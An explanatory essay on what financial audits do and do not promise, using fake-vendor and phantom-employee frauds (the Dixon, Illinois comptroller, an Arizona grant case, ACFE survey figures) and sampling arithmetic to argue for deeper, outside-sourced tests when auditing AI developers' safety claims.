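# Audit depth and auditor rotation: what financial audits teach about auditing AI developers' safety claims

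## What a financial audit promises, and what an AI safety audit is

In a financial audit, accountants from an outside firm check the yearly financial statements that an organisation's management has prepared, and publish an opinion on them. Lenders, investors and donors rely on that opinion because they cannot go through the books themselves. A favourable opinion, which accountants call "clean" or "unmodified", gives less assurance than many readers assume. An organisation can receive a clean opinion for a year in which it paid invoices from a supplier that never existed, or a salary to somebody who never worked there.

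The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), a national edition of the international standard on fraud, lists payments to fictitious suppliers and employees among its examples of such theft. It says that employees often steal amounts too small to matter to the accounts as a whole, and that false records often conceal the theft.

AI developers publish claims about the safety of their systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors check these claims, and uses financial auditing as one of its models. How good a model it is depends on what financial auditors undertake to do.

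### What the opinion covers

Under *International Standard on Auditing 200*, the general standard published by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), the auditor gives an opinion on whether the financial statements as a whole follow the applicable accounting rules "in all material respects". The auditor does not certify individual entries, such as a name on the payroll, or give assurance that the organisation will survive or is well managed.

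The auditor gives this opinion with *reasonable assurance*, which IFAC defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance. To reach it, the auditor has to bring "audit risk", the risk of approving accounts that are in fact materially wrong, down to an acceptably low level. Textbooks usually write audit risk as a product:

audit risk = risk that the accounts contain a material error × risk that the auditor's tests miss it

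If an auditor will tolerate an audit risk of 5% and thinks there is a 20% chance that a material error has slipped past the client's own controls, the auditor can accept tests that would miss such an error one time in four (0.05 ÷ 0.20). If the auditor puts that chance at 50%, the tests can miss the error only one time in ten. IFAC treats these quantities as matters of judgment that can't be measured precisely, but an auditor who trusts the client's payroll controls will test the payroll less. This is a problem because phantom employees get onto the payroll when those controls fail, or when the thief is the person who operates them.

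*Limited assurance* is the lower grade. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022), the local edition of the international standard for checking things other than past accounts, allows fewer procedures and a greater risk of a wrong conclusion, but requires the assurance to be meaningful to the people who rely on it. The conclusion is worded negatively. For a review of accounts, ISCA, Singapore's institute of chartered accountants, gives the wording as "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the statements are not fairly presented. Someone who had checked very little could truthfully sign that statement, so readers need to know how much checking was done.

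### Materiality and the $50,000 salary

An error is *material* if it could reasonably influence decisions that readers base on the accounts. In the United States, the test comes from the Supreme Court, which asks whether there is "a substantial likelihood" that the fact would matter to a reasonable investor. *AS 2810*, a standard issued by the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, repeats the court's phrase.

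Auditors turn this idea into a sum of money, usually by taking a percentage of a figure such as profit, revenue or total assets. *ISA (UK) 320* (2025), from Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), gives the examples of 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of total revenue or total expenses for a not-for-profit body. CPA Ireland's *Materiality and its Practicalities* gives common ranges of 0.5% to 1% of revenue and 1% to 2% of total assets, with the lower percentages for riskier clients.

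If a charity spends $100 million a year and its auditor sets materiality at 1% of expenses, the threshold is $1 million. A phantom employee on $50,000 a year costs a twentieth of that. A manufacturer with $100 million of sales and $8 million of profit would have a threshold of $400,000, still eight times the salary.

Small errors can add up, so auditors plan their tests around a lower figure called performance materiality. The FRC's *Communicating judgements on materiality and the scope of group audits*, which analysed 396 audit reports from 2021, found that the most common choice was 75% of overall materiality. For the charity that means $750,000, or fifteen phantom employees. The FRC's *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2017) describes how auditors use this figure to decide which parts of a business to examine, how large a sample to draw and which odd variances to pursue. Materiality therefore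 limits the search from the start of planning, before auditors have any findings to evaluate.

Materiality applies to the accounts for a single period, so a phantom employee who draws $50,000 a year for ten years costs the charity $500,000 without coming near the threshold in any one of them. In the simplest case, the theft hardly distorts the accounts, because the money really did leave the bank and the books correctly show it as spent. The only error is that they record it as wages instead of a loss to theft.

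A misstatement can also be material because of its nature. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants explains that even a small fraud by senior management is ordinarily material, because it casts doubt on the people responsible for the controls. But the FRC concedes that auditors cannot practicably design tests to catch every misstatement that would be material only because of its nature. If an auditor happens to discover that the finance director invented an employee, that matters a great deal, even though the audit was not designed to find it.

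### Evidence and management's word

*Audit evidence* is the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind the opinion. IFAC calls the client's accounting records an important source of evidence, and distinguishes the quantity of evidence from its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. More evidence may not make up for poor quality. For example, a hundred invoices from one forger support a payment no better than one invoice does.

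Some of the evidence is a *written representation*, a signed statement by management that something is true. Near the end of an audit, managers typically sign a letter confirming, among other things, that they have handed over all the relevant records and disclosed any fraud they know about. Auditors need the letter but may not base a conclusion on it alone. IFAC points out that a refusal to sign is also evidence. The letter is of little use in detecting a phantom employee, because a manager who is stealing will sign it, and so will an honest manager who doesn't know about the theft.

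A *documentation-based audit* relies mostly on records and statements from the audited party. IFAC acknowledges that such evidence has limits, because auditors have no legal power of search, cannot be certain that management has given them everything, and are neither trained nor expected to be experts in spotting forged documents. The IAASB's *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), the revised fraud standard from the board that writes the international auditing rules, requires auditors to investigate when something leads them to think a document may not be authentic. A forgery that raises no suspicion does not trigger this duty.

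### The expectation gap

Accountants use the term *expectation gap* for the difference between what the public expects of an audit and what auditors agree to do. The IAASB acknowledges that recent corporate failures and fraud cases have shaken confidence in financial reporting and brought calls for stronger standards. In its 2017 review, the FRC identified materiality as part of the gap because investors and the public often do not know that the threshold exists or how auditors use it.

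The IAASB makes the auditor responsible for obtaining reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of *material* misstatement due to fraud, while management and the board have the primary duty to prevent and detect fraud. The auditor's responsibility therefore covers a fraud big enough to mislead investors, but usually not a single salary paid to a nonexistent employee. Under IFAC's standard, the later discovery of a material fraud does not by itself show that the auditor did the work badly. Practitioners sometimes understate the auditor's responsibility when they answer the public. For example, an article that ISACA, an association of IT auditors, republished in 2019 flatly states that audits are not designed to detect fraud.

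The revised fraud standard applies to financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, and the FRC's *ISA (UK) 240*, the British version, takes effect from the same date. Under the changes described in the IAASB's July 2025 fact sheet, auditors must learn how the client's whistleblower programme works and design tests that are not biased towards confirming what management has told them. Before finishing, they must check again whether they have enough evidence about fraud. When they come across a fraud, they must find out enough to judge its effect on the audit, and may drop it only if it is clearly inconsequential. These changes should help with large frauds, and with small ones that somebody has already noticed. But the board kept the materiality threshold, so auditors still have no duty to look for the $50,000 salary.

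*The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) assesses how well auditors keep the narrower promise and judges the accuracy of their opinions to be extraordinarily high. It estimates that the market value lost around disclosures of material restatements, in which companies correct published accounts, is about 0.025% of average annual market value. Yet the chair of the PCAOB called a 46% deficiency rate in the regulator's inspections "unacceptably high". Both can be true because even a poor audit will usually end in a correct opinion if most accounts are roughly right before the auditor arrives. Restatements also reveal only the errors that somebody later found. A long run of correct opinions is therefore weak evidence about what an auditor would do with false accounts.

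### Discovering a problem and reporting it

Auditing scholars have a definition that deals with that case directly. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the probability, as the market judges it, that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, name this as one of the two most cited definitions. The other, from DeFond and Zhang in 2014, is "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality". It is broader, and covers an auditor who helps to turn decent accounts into good ones. DeAngelo's fits the fake vendor better, because there is a definite fact to find and then a choice about whether to disclose it. As a formula:

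audit quality = chance of discovering the breach × chance of reporting it once discovered

The overall chance that an auditor discovers a problem and reports it is the product of the two chances, so it can't exceed the lower one. Suppose an auditor has a 10% chance of discovering a phantom employee and an 80% chance of reporting one once discovered. The overall chance is 8%. Perfect honesty would raise that only to 10%, while better tests that raised the chance of discovery to 50% would raise it to 40%. If the auditor instead had a 90% chance of discovery but only a 20% chance of reporting, for fear of losing the client, the overall chance would be 18%, and better testing could raise it to at most 20%.

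*Audit depth* is how far the auditor's tests reach past the supplied records to the things those records describe. It mainly affects discovery. An auditor who visits the supplier's address can learn that there is no warehouse there, which the supplier's invoices would not show. *Rotation* mainly affects reporting. A rotation rule replaces the partner who leads the audit, or the audit firm, after a set number of years, in the hope that an auditor with weaker ties to the client and less future income at stake will speak up more readily. Rotation can also affect discovery, because a new auditor may notice what the old one had stopped seeing, or miss things through not knowing the business. But a new auditor who runs the same tests on the same forged invoices will have little more to report than the old one did. Depth can also help with reporting, because management finds it harder to argue away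 a finding based on direct observation.

### AI safety documents and AI audits

AI developers describe the safety of their systems in several kinds of document. The names vary from company to company and the contents overlap.

| Document | What it contains |
|---|---|
| System card | An account, usually published with a new model, of how the developer tested it, what behaviour and risks the tests revealed, and which safeguards are in place |
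| Safety framework | A standing policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer watches for and what it will do if a model reaches them |
| Risk report | The developer's assessment of how much danger its models pose at a given time, allowing for its safeguards |
| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use |
| Evaluation report | The method and results of specific tests, for instance of whether a model can help somebody carry out a cyberattack |

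Outside testers write some of the evaluation reports, but the developer writes most of the rest of this *safety documentation*, so it resembles the accounts that management prepares more than the auditor's opinion. The developer also decides what goes into its system cards, though these often cite third-party findings, as Brundage and colleagues observe, and those third parties occasionally had access to non-public information.

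Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous check by an outside party that verifies the developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates how well its systems and practices meet the applicable standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access" to information that the developer does not publish. "Frontier" here means general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. *Verification* means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as the developer's figure for the computing power used in training. *Evaluation* means measuring or analysing the properties of the system or of the organisation that runs it. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants draws a comparable distinction in assurance work on other subjects, between an attestation engagement, in which someone else does the measuring and the practitioner reports on the result, and a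 direct engagement, in which the practitioner does the measuring. An AI auditor who reviews the developer's test results is doing something close to an attestation engagement, while one who runs new tests on the model is closer to a direct engagement.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to much more than a finished report, including the model's internals, the training process, governance records and interviews with staff. They grade the confidence an auditor can offer on a four-step scale, and want access to increase with it. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, including its information security, the models it uses only internally and how it makes decisions about safety.

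This is a proposal, and as of January 2026 practice fell far short of it, according to the paper. Most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. Developers that gave assessors more access usually did so under private contracts, and could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The paper's complaints about public information concern both parts of DeAngelo's definition. Outsiders rarely learn the precise conditions of a test, which makes a flaw in it hard to discover, and they rarely learn whether somebody softened or withheld a negative finding, which is a failure of reporting.

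Materiality is harder to apply to AI safety audits. A financial auditor can call a $50,000 error small because the rest of the accounts are also in dollars. A false statement that a safeguard was on during a test has no obvious size, and it may be harmless or may invalidate the whole safety argument. The closest equivalent in accounting is fraud that is material because of its nature, whatever the amount. The FRC says auditors cannot practicably design all their tests to find errors of this kind, but looking for them would be a large part of an AI auditor's job.

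## How fake vendors and phantom employees pass a routine audit

Suppose the purchasing manager of a manufacturer with $100 million of sales invents a cleaning company and bills the manufacturer $7,500 a month for its services for a year. The theft comes to $90,000, less than a quarter of the $400,000 at which the manufacturer's auditor might set materiality, so the auditor has no duty to look for it. Even if the auditor selects one of the payments for testing, it will probably pass, because the manager has prepared the paperwork that an auditor normally asks for.

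### A fake vendor, document by document

The manager in this example can add suppliers to the company's list and place orders, and knows what the accounts department expects to see. The scheme leaves a trail like this:

| Step | Document the auditor sees | Why it agrees with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier record | An entry in the supplier list, with a name, a mailbox address and a bank account | The manager copies these details onto every invoice |
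| Order | A purchase order for monthly cleaning at $7,500 | The manager chose the service and the price |
| Receipt | A job sheet confirming that the cleaners came | The manager signed it, or asked a trusting colleague to |
| Invoice | A bill on the cleaning company's letterhead | The manager typed it with the order to hand |
| Approval | A signature or an electronic approval | Whoever approved it saw the same matching papers |
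| Payment | A line on the bank statement | The money really did go to the account in the supplier record |
| Ledger entry | $7,500 under cleaning costs | A clerk or the accounting software copied it from the invoice |

Only the bank statement really comes from outside the company. It shows that the company sent $7,500 to a particular account, but not who controls that account.

Fake invoices for cleaning suit a thief because cleaning leaves nothing to count afterwards. The method also works with goods, although a stock count might later reveal that they are missing. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) gives the example of an employee who embezzles payments for fictitious inventory by creating false purchase orders, shipping documents and invoices.

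### Vouching and matching

*Vouching* means checking a ledger entry against the invoice, order and receipt that support it. Many companies do a *three-way match* before they pay a bill, checking that these three documents agree on the item, quantity and price. The auditor may repeat the match on a sample of payments, or check that the company's staff or software carried it out.

The three-way match is good at catching honest mistakes, such as a supplier delivering 80 boxes and billing for 100, or a clerk typing $75,000 instead of $7,500. But it is also a clear example of the IAASB's warning that procedures that work against error may not work against fraud.

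Auditors vouch payments to test whether the recorded transactions took place, which the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, calls "existence or occurrence." They see only that several documents show the same name, number and amount. To infer that the transaction took place, they have to assume that the people who wrote the documents knew the facts and were honest. If one dishonest person wrote all the documents, they will match even if nobody did the work.

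A match then tells the auditor little about whether a supplier is real. Suppose a company has 2,000 suppliers, ten of them fake. Honest suppliers' paperwork matches 97% of the time, because honest people make slips, and the thief's matches 99% of the time. A supplier picked at random has a 0.5% chance of being fake, and once its documents have matched, that chance rises slightly, to 0.51%. If fake suppliers could pass the test only 10% of the time, and honest ones still passed 97% of the time, a match would lower the chance to about 0.05%.

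Matching provides much better evidence when different people write the documents. If a warehouse worker who has never met the purchasing manager signs for each delivery, the manager can't fake the receipt without help. Companies separate duties for this reason, and auditors can trust a match more when they find that duties are well separated. The protection disappears when colleagues collude, when one person does everything in a small office, or when a senior manager tells a junior one to sign.

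The PCAOB ranks evidence similarly. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. A purchasing manager's forged invoice comes from inside the company, and the auditor gets it from the client's own files, but it looks like outside evidence because it has another company's name at the top.

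### A phantom employee

A phantom employee can be an invented person or a real one who does no work for the organisation. The scheme requires someone to add the phantom to the payroll, supply hours and wage details, generate the pay, and get it to the phantom or an accomplice, according to the Arizona Auditor General's *Payroll Disbursement Frauds* (2021), a warning to public bodies in the state.

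The auditor first sees a personnel file containing a job application, a contract and tax forms. The thief wrote these, or entered the same name and salary in the payroll system, so the two agree. The hours come from a timesheet signed by a supervisor, who may be the thief. Salaried staff may not fill in timesheets at all, so the thief has one less document to forge. The payroll software then calculates gross pay, deductions and net pay from the details already entered, so the pay register automatically matches the file. The bank sends the net pay to the account number in the payroll record. The ledger includes the phantom's salary in total wages and doesn't list it separately.

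An auditor can follow a phantom employee's salary from the payroll register to the contract, the timesheet and the bank transfer without finding a discrepancy. None of these checks requires the auditor, or any other honest person, to have met the employee.

Real thieves are often less thorough. The Journal of Accountancy's *Keep Ghosts Off the Payroll* (2002) describes a payroll specialist at a large Florida nonprofit who stole $112,000 over two years. He watched a colleague type her password and used it to add phantom employees to the system, with invented names and the Social Security numbers of dead people. He gave them employee numbers above the range for which the software made tax deductions, and had their pay deposited in his own bank account, knowing that his bank did not compare the name on a deposit with the name on the account. His supervisor had to approve each payroll, so he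 prepared a fake summary for the supervisor to sign, and the supervisor did not notice that the typeface was wrong.

An outside auditor caught the thief during routine testing, after noticing that the copy of one pay cheque was white. The partner in charge told his staff to trace the payment through the system, and they found that the employee was missing from the payroll register. Three more names were also missing, and their pay went to the same bank account. According to the article, the auditor "got lucky". The phantom employees also had no personnel files and no tax withheld, but a more patient thief could have created the files and withheld the tax.

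### When auditors may take a record as genuine

International auditing standards have long allowed auditors to accept records and documents as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise. The revised fraud standard no longer includes the sentence saying so. The IAASB staff's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) describes the deletion as one of several changes meant to reinforce professional scepticism.

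People who commented on the draft disagreed about the deletion. Accounting firms and professional bodies feared that readers would think it created a new duty to check whether documents were authentic. Audit regulators wanted the board to go further and remove the same idea from the guidance to ISA 200, the general standard. The board kept the deletion in the fraud standard but left ISA 200 for a separate project on audit evidence, so the presumption remains there for now.

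The change is smaller in practice than it sounds, because the new guidance states that auditors do not have to perform procedures specifically designed to reveal whether a document is false. The IAASB now lists signs that might raise enough suspicion to require an investigation, including duplicated serial numbers, unexpected logos or addresses, a change of font, missing information, and an electronic file last edited after it was supposedly completed. An auditor with doubts can question staff, contact the third party directly, bring in an expert or use software that tests authenticity. The list should help against careless forgers, but a purchasing manager who designs a tidy letterhead and numbers the invoices in order will not set off any of these warnings.

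The board also rejected a proposal to require a "suspicious mindset" because it wanted to keep an ordinary audit distinct from a forensic one, in which investigators start from an allegation. For a company with a January-to-December financial year, the new standard first applies to its 2027 accounts.

American rules for listed companies are much the same. Under *AS 1105*, an auditor need not be "an expert in document authentication", but must do extra work when conditions suggest that a document may be false or that somebody has changed its terms. A newer paragraph goes a little further for electronic information that a company received from outside and passed on to its auditor. According to a PCAOB (2025) release, it applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and must either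 test whether the company altered it or test the controls over it. This should make it harder to doctor a real supplier's invoice. It is less clear whether it would stop an invoice from a made-up supplier, since there is no original to compare it with. That would depend on how closely the auditor examined the source.

### Dixon, Illinois

Rita Crundwell stole $53.7 million over two decades from Dixon, Illinois, a city of about 15,700 people (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois, *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*). She had started work in the city's finance department while still at school and became comptroller in 1983.

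In December 1990 she opened a secret bank account in the city's name and labelled it a reserve fund. Its initials stood for a sewer account that did not exist. She moved money from the city's real accounts into its Capital Development Fund and from there into the secret account, which she used to pay for horses, houses and vehicles. She took $181,000 in 1991, $5.8 million in 2008, and an average of more than $2.5 million a year, or about $160 per resident. At budget meetings she blamed the city's lack of funds on the economy and on late payments from the state.

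To satisfy the auditors, she made 159 false invoices from the State of Illinois. On September 8, 2009, for example, she wrote two cheques on city accounts, for $150,000 and $200,000, and paid both into the Capital Development Fund. Later that day she wrote a $350,000 cheque on the fund, payable to "Treasurer", and put it in the secret account. A false invoice showed that the city owed the state $350,000 for a sewer project. Then she moved $225,000 to her horse business to pay for a quarter horse called Pizzazzy Lady.

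An auditor checking that payment against its supporting documents would have found a cheque and an invoice for the same amount, and a plausible reason for a city to owe the state money. The weak point in the fraud was the sewer project, which the auditor could have asked to see. Shaw Local's *Dixon to recoup $40 million* (2013), citing court papers, reported that two employees of the audit firm, Clifton Gunderson (later CliftonLarsonAllen), testified that the firm did not verify the projects on the false invoices.

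The forgeries were also poor. Devon Bruce, the city's lawyer, told the television station WQAD that they lacked the state transport department's logo and a phone number, used a different font and misspelled the word "section". He counted more than 170, slightly more than the prosecutors did. He thought a two-minute phone call to the department would have exposed the fraud. Bruce was suing the auditors, so he had reason to make their task sound easy. Still, the revised international standard lists faults of this kind as grounds for doubt.

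The annual audits did not expose the theft. Crundwell collected the city's mail herself, and when she was away she had relatives or colleagues set aside her letters, including the statements for the secret account. In 2011 she took 12 weeks of unpaid leave on top of her paid holiday. The employee standing in for her asked for all the city's bank statements, found an account nobody recognised and took the records to the mayor, who went to the authorities. Crundwell pleaded guilty to wire fraud in November 2012, and a federal judge sentenced her to 19 years and 7 months in prison.

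The stand-in obtained complete statements, which the auditors had apparently tried and failed to get. In court filings, the city's lawyer accused Fifth Third Bank of leaving out the secret account when auditors asked it about all the city's accounts. If that is right, the auditors did once look beyond Crundwell's paperwork, but the bank gave them an incomplete answer.

The city had also changed its auditor partway through the fraud. Clifton, which kept Dixon's books and ran its payroll as well as auditing it, told the city in 2005 that federal rules now required an independent audit. Samuel Card, an accountant in a six-person office in nearby Sterling, took over. He later testified that Clifton's staff still did the audit work and that he and his mother only reviewed and signed it, according to Shaw Local (2013). Clifton denied this and said it had only put the city's figures into the proper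 format, although it referred to "audit field work" in emails to Crundwell. Shaw Local also reported that Card's firm billed the city $40,000 in total between 2006 and 2011, while Clifton billed over $33,000 a year from 2010 to 2012 for its supposedly lesser role.

Whichever account is true, the theft peaked three years after the new auditor arrived. The state's licensing regulator later barred Card from renewing his licence for at least ten years. In its order, reproduced by Edgar County Watchdogs (2015), a local website, the regulator faulted him for relying inappropriately on the city and on Clifton. Although a different auditor now signed Dixon's audit report, he still depended on the same people for his evidence.

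The city sued both firms and the bank for negligence in failing to detect the theft, which in DeAngelo's terms is a failure of discovery, not of reporting. They settled in September 2013 for $40 million, of which CliftonLarsonAllen paid $35.15 million, the bank $3.85 million and Card's firm $1 million. No court ruled on who was at fault. CliftonLarsonAllen's chief executive spoke of "a shared responsibility" for the fraud going undetected, which is partly fair, since the city let one person handle its accounts, invoices and mail. But the size of the firm's payment suggests that it doubted it could persuade a jury that a routine audit could not have caught her.

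### Thirty-four personnel files in Arizona

Crundwell's invoices had to satisfy annual auditors, whereas the head of a security company in Arizona had to satisfy officials who were already acting on a tip. The Arizona Auditor General's *Arizona Governor's Office of Economic Recovery Theft and Fraudulent Schemes* (2012) describes a special investigation of a grant rather than company accounts, but the officials' review worked like a documentation-based audit.

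The governor's office had paid the company $250,000 in September 2011 to help it move its headquarters from Irvine, California. To support the claim, the chief executive submitted a five-page spreadsheet listing over 300 California employees and $324,960 in gross pay for two weeks. The investigators concluded that neither the headquarters nor the employees existed.

That November, after a former employee alleged misconduct, the governor's office asked to see a sample of personnel files and arranged a visit for December 14. According to the investigators, the chief executive started making the files on December 13. He asked an administrative assistant to fill in and sign job applications for the fictitious staff, but the assistant refused. At 11:05 that night he emailed to postpone the visit by a day, citing a nonexistent emergency board meeting in San Francisco. When the officials arrived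 on December 15, he had 34 files ready.

One official noticed that some employees had signed their job applications and employment eligibility forms on inconsistent dates. The chief executive said he had made them sign again. The official thought this odd but did not pursue it, and the review recorded no deficiencies.

After a second complaint in March 2012, the Auditor General's staff tried to contact the people in the same 34 files and could not confirm the contact details in any file. Some addresses had apartment numbers that did not exist, and several were the main campus of the University of California, Los Angeles. Thirty files had Social Security numbers, all invalid or registered to somebody else, and the other four had none. The leasing agent for the supposed headquarters told investigators that the company had never rented it. A grand jury indicted the chief executive on 12 felony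 counts in October 2012, though an indictment does not establish guilt.

The two reviews used the same files and reached opposite results. In December, officials checked whether the paperwork was in order and accepted an explanation from the man who had supplied it. The later investigators checked the claims in the files with other people. The officials had also given weeks of notice, which was more than enough time to make the files, since that took about two days.

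The forgeries in Florida, Dixon and Arizona all had visible faults, which may be because investigators mostly learn about careless forgers. Routine audits do sometimes catch the careless ones. The Arizona Auditor General's *Yavapai County Education Service Agency* reports that staff on a county's 2012 annual audit noticed discrepancies in some grant documents, and that the resulting investigation uncovered four false invoices worth $19,473. The auditors noticed the discrepancies by checking documents against one another.

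### What 2,402 cases show

Individual cases can't show how often auditors find such frauds. The largest set of figures comes from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), the professional body for fraud investigators. ACFE members reported on 2,402 cases of people stealing from or defrauding the organisations they worked for, all investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

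Tips first exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from employees. The organisations' own internal auditors found 15%. External auditors found 2%, although 83% of the organisations had an external audit of their accounts at the time. These figures suggest that external auditors were the first to detect about one in forty of the frauds at organisations that had them. The median loss in the frauds they detected was over $300,000, against $104,000 for all cases, as one would expect of auditors who plan their work around materiality.

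Billing schemes, the category that includes fake vendors, appeared in 21% of cases, with a median loss of $90,000, and ran for a median of 14 months before detection. Payroll schemes, which include phantom employees, appeared in 10%, with a median loss of $63,000, and lasted a median of 13 months. The billing figures also cover staff who make the company pay for their personal purchases, and the payroll figures also cover real employees who inflate their hours. Organisations with fewer than 100 employees reported both types more often than larger ones, perhaps because they have fewer people to share the work.

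Perpetrators created false physical documents in 39% of all cases and altered genuine ones in 33%. Only 11% made no attempt to conceal the fraud.

The ACFE also compared organisations that had a given safeguard with those that did not:

| Safeguard | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
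| External audit of accounts | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 months | 15 months |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 months | 18 months |

Surprise audits did very well, plausibly because a thief with no warning has no time to prepare 34 files. But these are correlations. A code of conduct is also associated with a halving of the median loss, and the document itself is unlikely to stop that much theft. Organisations that write codes of conduct probably tend to do other useful things too, and the same may be true of those that carry out surprise audits. Surprise audits were also more common in larger organisations, at 52% of those with at least 100 employees against 16% of smaller ones.

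The 2% figure is also an incomplete measure of what external audits achieve. The survey includes only frauds that somebody detected and a certified examiner investigated, so it can't show how many went unnoticed. It counts only the first detection, which favors colleagues who are there every day over an auditor who comes once a year. And it can't measure deterrence, because a theft abandoned for fear of the auditor never becomes a case. External audits might prevent a good deal of fraud while detecting little. The figures support only the narrower claim that, when a fraud is already under way, the external auditor is rarely the one who uncovers it.

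### The auditors' reply

Auditors answer that this is not what their clients pay them for. *Fraud Audits Are Becoming More Stringent*, an article on the revised standard by the accounting firm Crowe, warns managers that "the auditor should have caught that" is no substitute for good internal controls. Managers see the business every day and decide who may add a supplier or an employee, so it makes sense for them to have the main responsibility for stopping small thefts.

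Confirming that every employee exists would also be expensive. If each check took an auditor one hour at $150, checking a workforce of 1,500 would cost $225,000 a year. In most years the auditor would find nothing, and in a bad year perhaps one phantom employee's salary of $50,000. Owners and donors could reasonably prefer to accept the occasional theft.

This is a strong argument against checking everybody, but a much weaker one against a few cheap tests. In Florida, a search for employees who shared a bank account would have turned up all four phantoms, and in Dixon a telephone call might have been enough to expose the fraud. Auditors also miss frauds for reasons other than the cost of thorough work. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the SEC, the American securities regulator, cites enforcement cases in which the agency alleged that auditors had ignored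 red flags and contradictory information.

The reply also applies only to small thefts. Some commenters on the draft fraud standard wanted the IAASB to state that auditors have no responsibility for detecting fraud, but the board refused. Crundwell stole enough to make Dixon cut its budget and put off repaving its streets, yet her invoices passed audits for two decades.

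## Audit tests that reach beyond the client's paperwork

An audit test reaches beyond the client's paperwork when it depends on something the forger does not control. In Dixon, a phone call to the State of Illinois would have been such a test. These tests vary widely in cost, and a determined forger can beat most of them with enough effort or help.

### Who controls the evidence

The table ranks the evidence about the purchasing manager's invented cleaning company from weakest to strongest. The evidence is stronger when the client has less control over it.

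| Evidence | Example | What the forger has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Management's word | The manager tells the auditor that the cleaners come every week | Lie, and remember the lie |
| The client's own records | The order, the job sheet and the entry in the supplier list | Write records that agree with one another, which may take a colleague's password or signature |
| Outside documents in the client's files | The cleaning company's invoice, or a bank statement | Imitate another organisation's paper, or edit a genuine file |
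| External confirmation | A reply that a bank sends straight to the auditor | Give the auditor a false address, intercept the reply, or recruit somebody at the bank |
| The auditor's own observation | The auditor turns up one evening and looks for the cleaners | Stage the scene, which takes people, props and advance warning |

One person working alone can produce false statements, records and invoices. Faking a bank's confirmation usually requires controlling the mail or having an accomplice at the bank, and an accomplice can refuse, make a mistake or go to the police.

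The PCAOB's standard on evidence adds that original documents are generally more reliable than scans and photocopies, and that questioning the company's staff is not enough on its own. It also warns that observation covers only the moment the auditor is watching, and that people may behave differently when they know somebody is watching.

The ranking has exceptions, because an outside source is only useful if it is independent of the forger. If the auditor writes to the cleaning company to confirm a bill for $7,500, the purchasing manager will open the letter and confirm it. Wood's *Ghosts on the Ledger* describes an employee of the drug company Takeda who stole $2.3 million through fake invoices from a consulting firm. The firm's website and blog were also fake, so an auditor who looked it up online would have found more of the forger's work. It would have been safer to ask somebody with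 no stake in the answer, such as the tax authority or the landlord at the firm's address.

### Depth and sample size

Auditors rarely test every payment. Suppose 30 of the 10,000 payments a company makes in a year, or 0.3%, go to fake vendors. Let *p* be that share, *n* the number of payments the auditor tests, and *d* the chance that testing a payment to a fake vendor reveals that the vendor is fake.

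A single pick catches a fake only if the payment is fake and the test exposes it, which has a chance of p × d. The chance that the pick catches nothing is therefore 1 − p·d. If the picks are random and independent, the chance that all *n* of them catch nothing is (1 − p·d) multiplied by itself *n* times. So:

chance of catching at least one fake = 1 − (1 − p·d)^n

With p at 0.3%, the formula gives these results:

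| Payments tested (n) | Chance that the test exposes a fake it meets (d) | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 0.9% |
| 600 | 5% | 8.6% |
| 60 | 90% | 15% |
| 600 | 90% | 80% |
| Any number | 0% | 0% |

Vouching might have a *d* of about 5% when the forgeries are competent. Vouching 600 payments instead of 60 would then raise the chance of catching a fake from 0.9% to 8.6%. Testing just 60 payments with a deeper test, one with a *d* of 90%, would raise it to 15%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need to test about 1,100 payments with the deeper test, while the formula gives about 20,000 for vouching, twice as many as the company made. If the forgeries are good enough to make vouching's *d* zero, even vouching every payment would not catch a fake.

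The formula assumes that the auditor picks payments at random. In practice, auditors often pick all the payments above a certain amount, or those that look odd. The formula therefore overstates the chance of catching a thief who sends small, ordinary-looking invoices and understates it for one who sends large ones.

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem, because one forger usually makes all of a scheme's documents. Suppose *d* averages 5% because one forger in twenty makes a visible mistake on every invoice and the other nineteen make none. An auditor facing one of the nineteen will find nothing, however many invoices are checked. Across all twenty, the chance of success cannot exceed 5%, and a sample of 600 succeeds 4.2% of the time, rather than the 8.6% calculated under independence. This is probably closer to how forgery works, so the table may well overstate the value of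 large samples of shallow tests.

### Searching the whole file

Software can compare every record in a file, so sample size is no longer a limit. The PCAOB lists automation among the circumstances in which an auditor might test every item. For payroll, Wood suggests searching for employees who share a bank account, address or Social Security number, and for people who are paid without any time entries or a manager. An auditor can also compare suppliers' bank accounts with those of employees. If the purchasing manager has the cleaning company's money paid into his salary account, the comparison will expose him, even if the auditor would never have picked one of his invoices.

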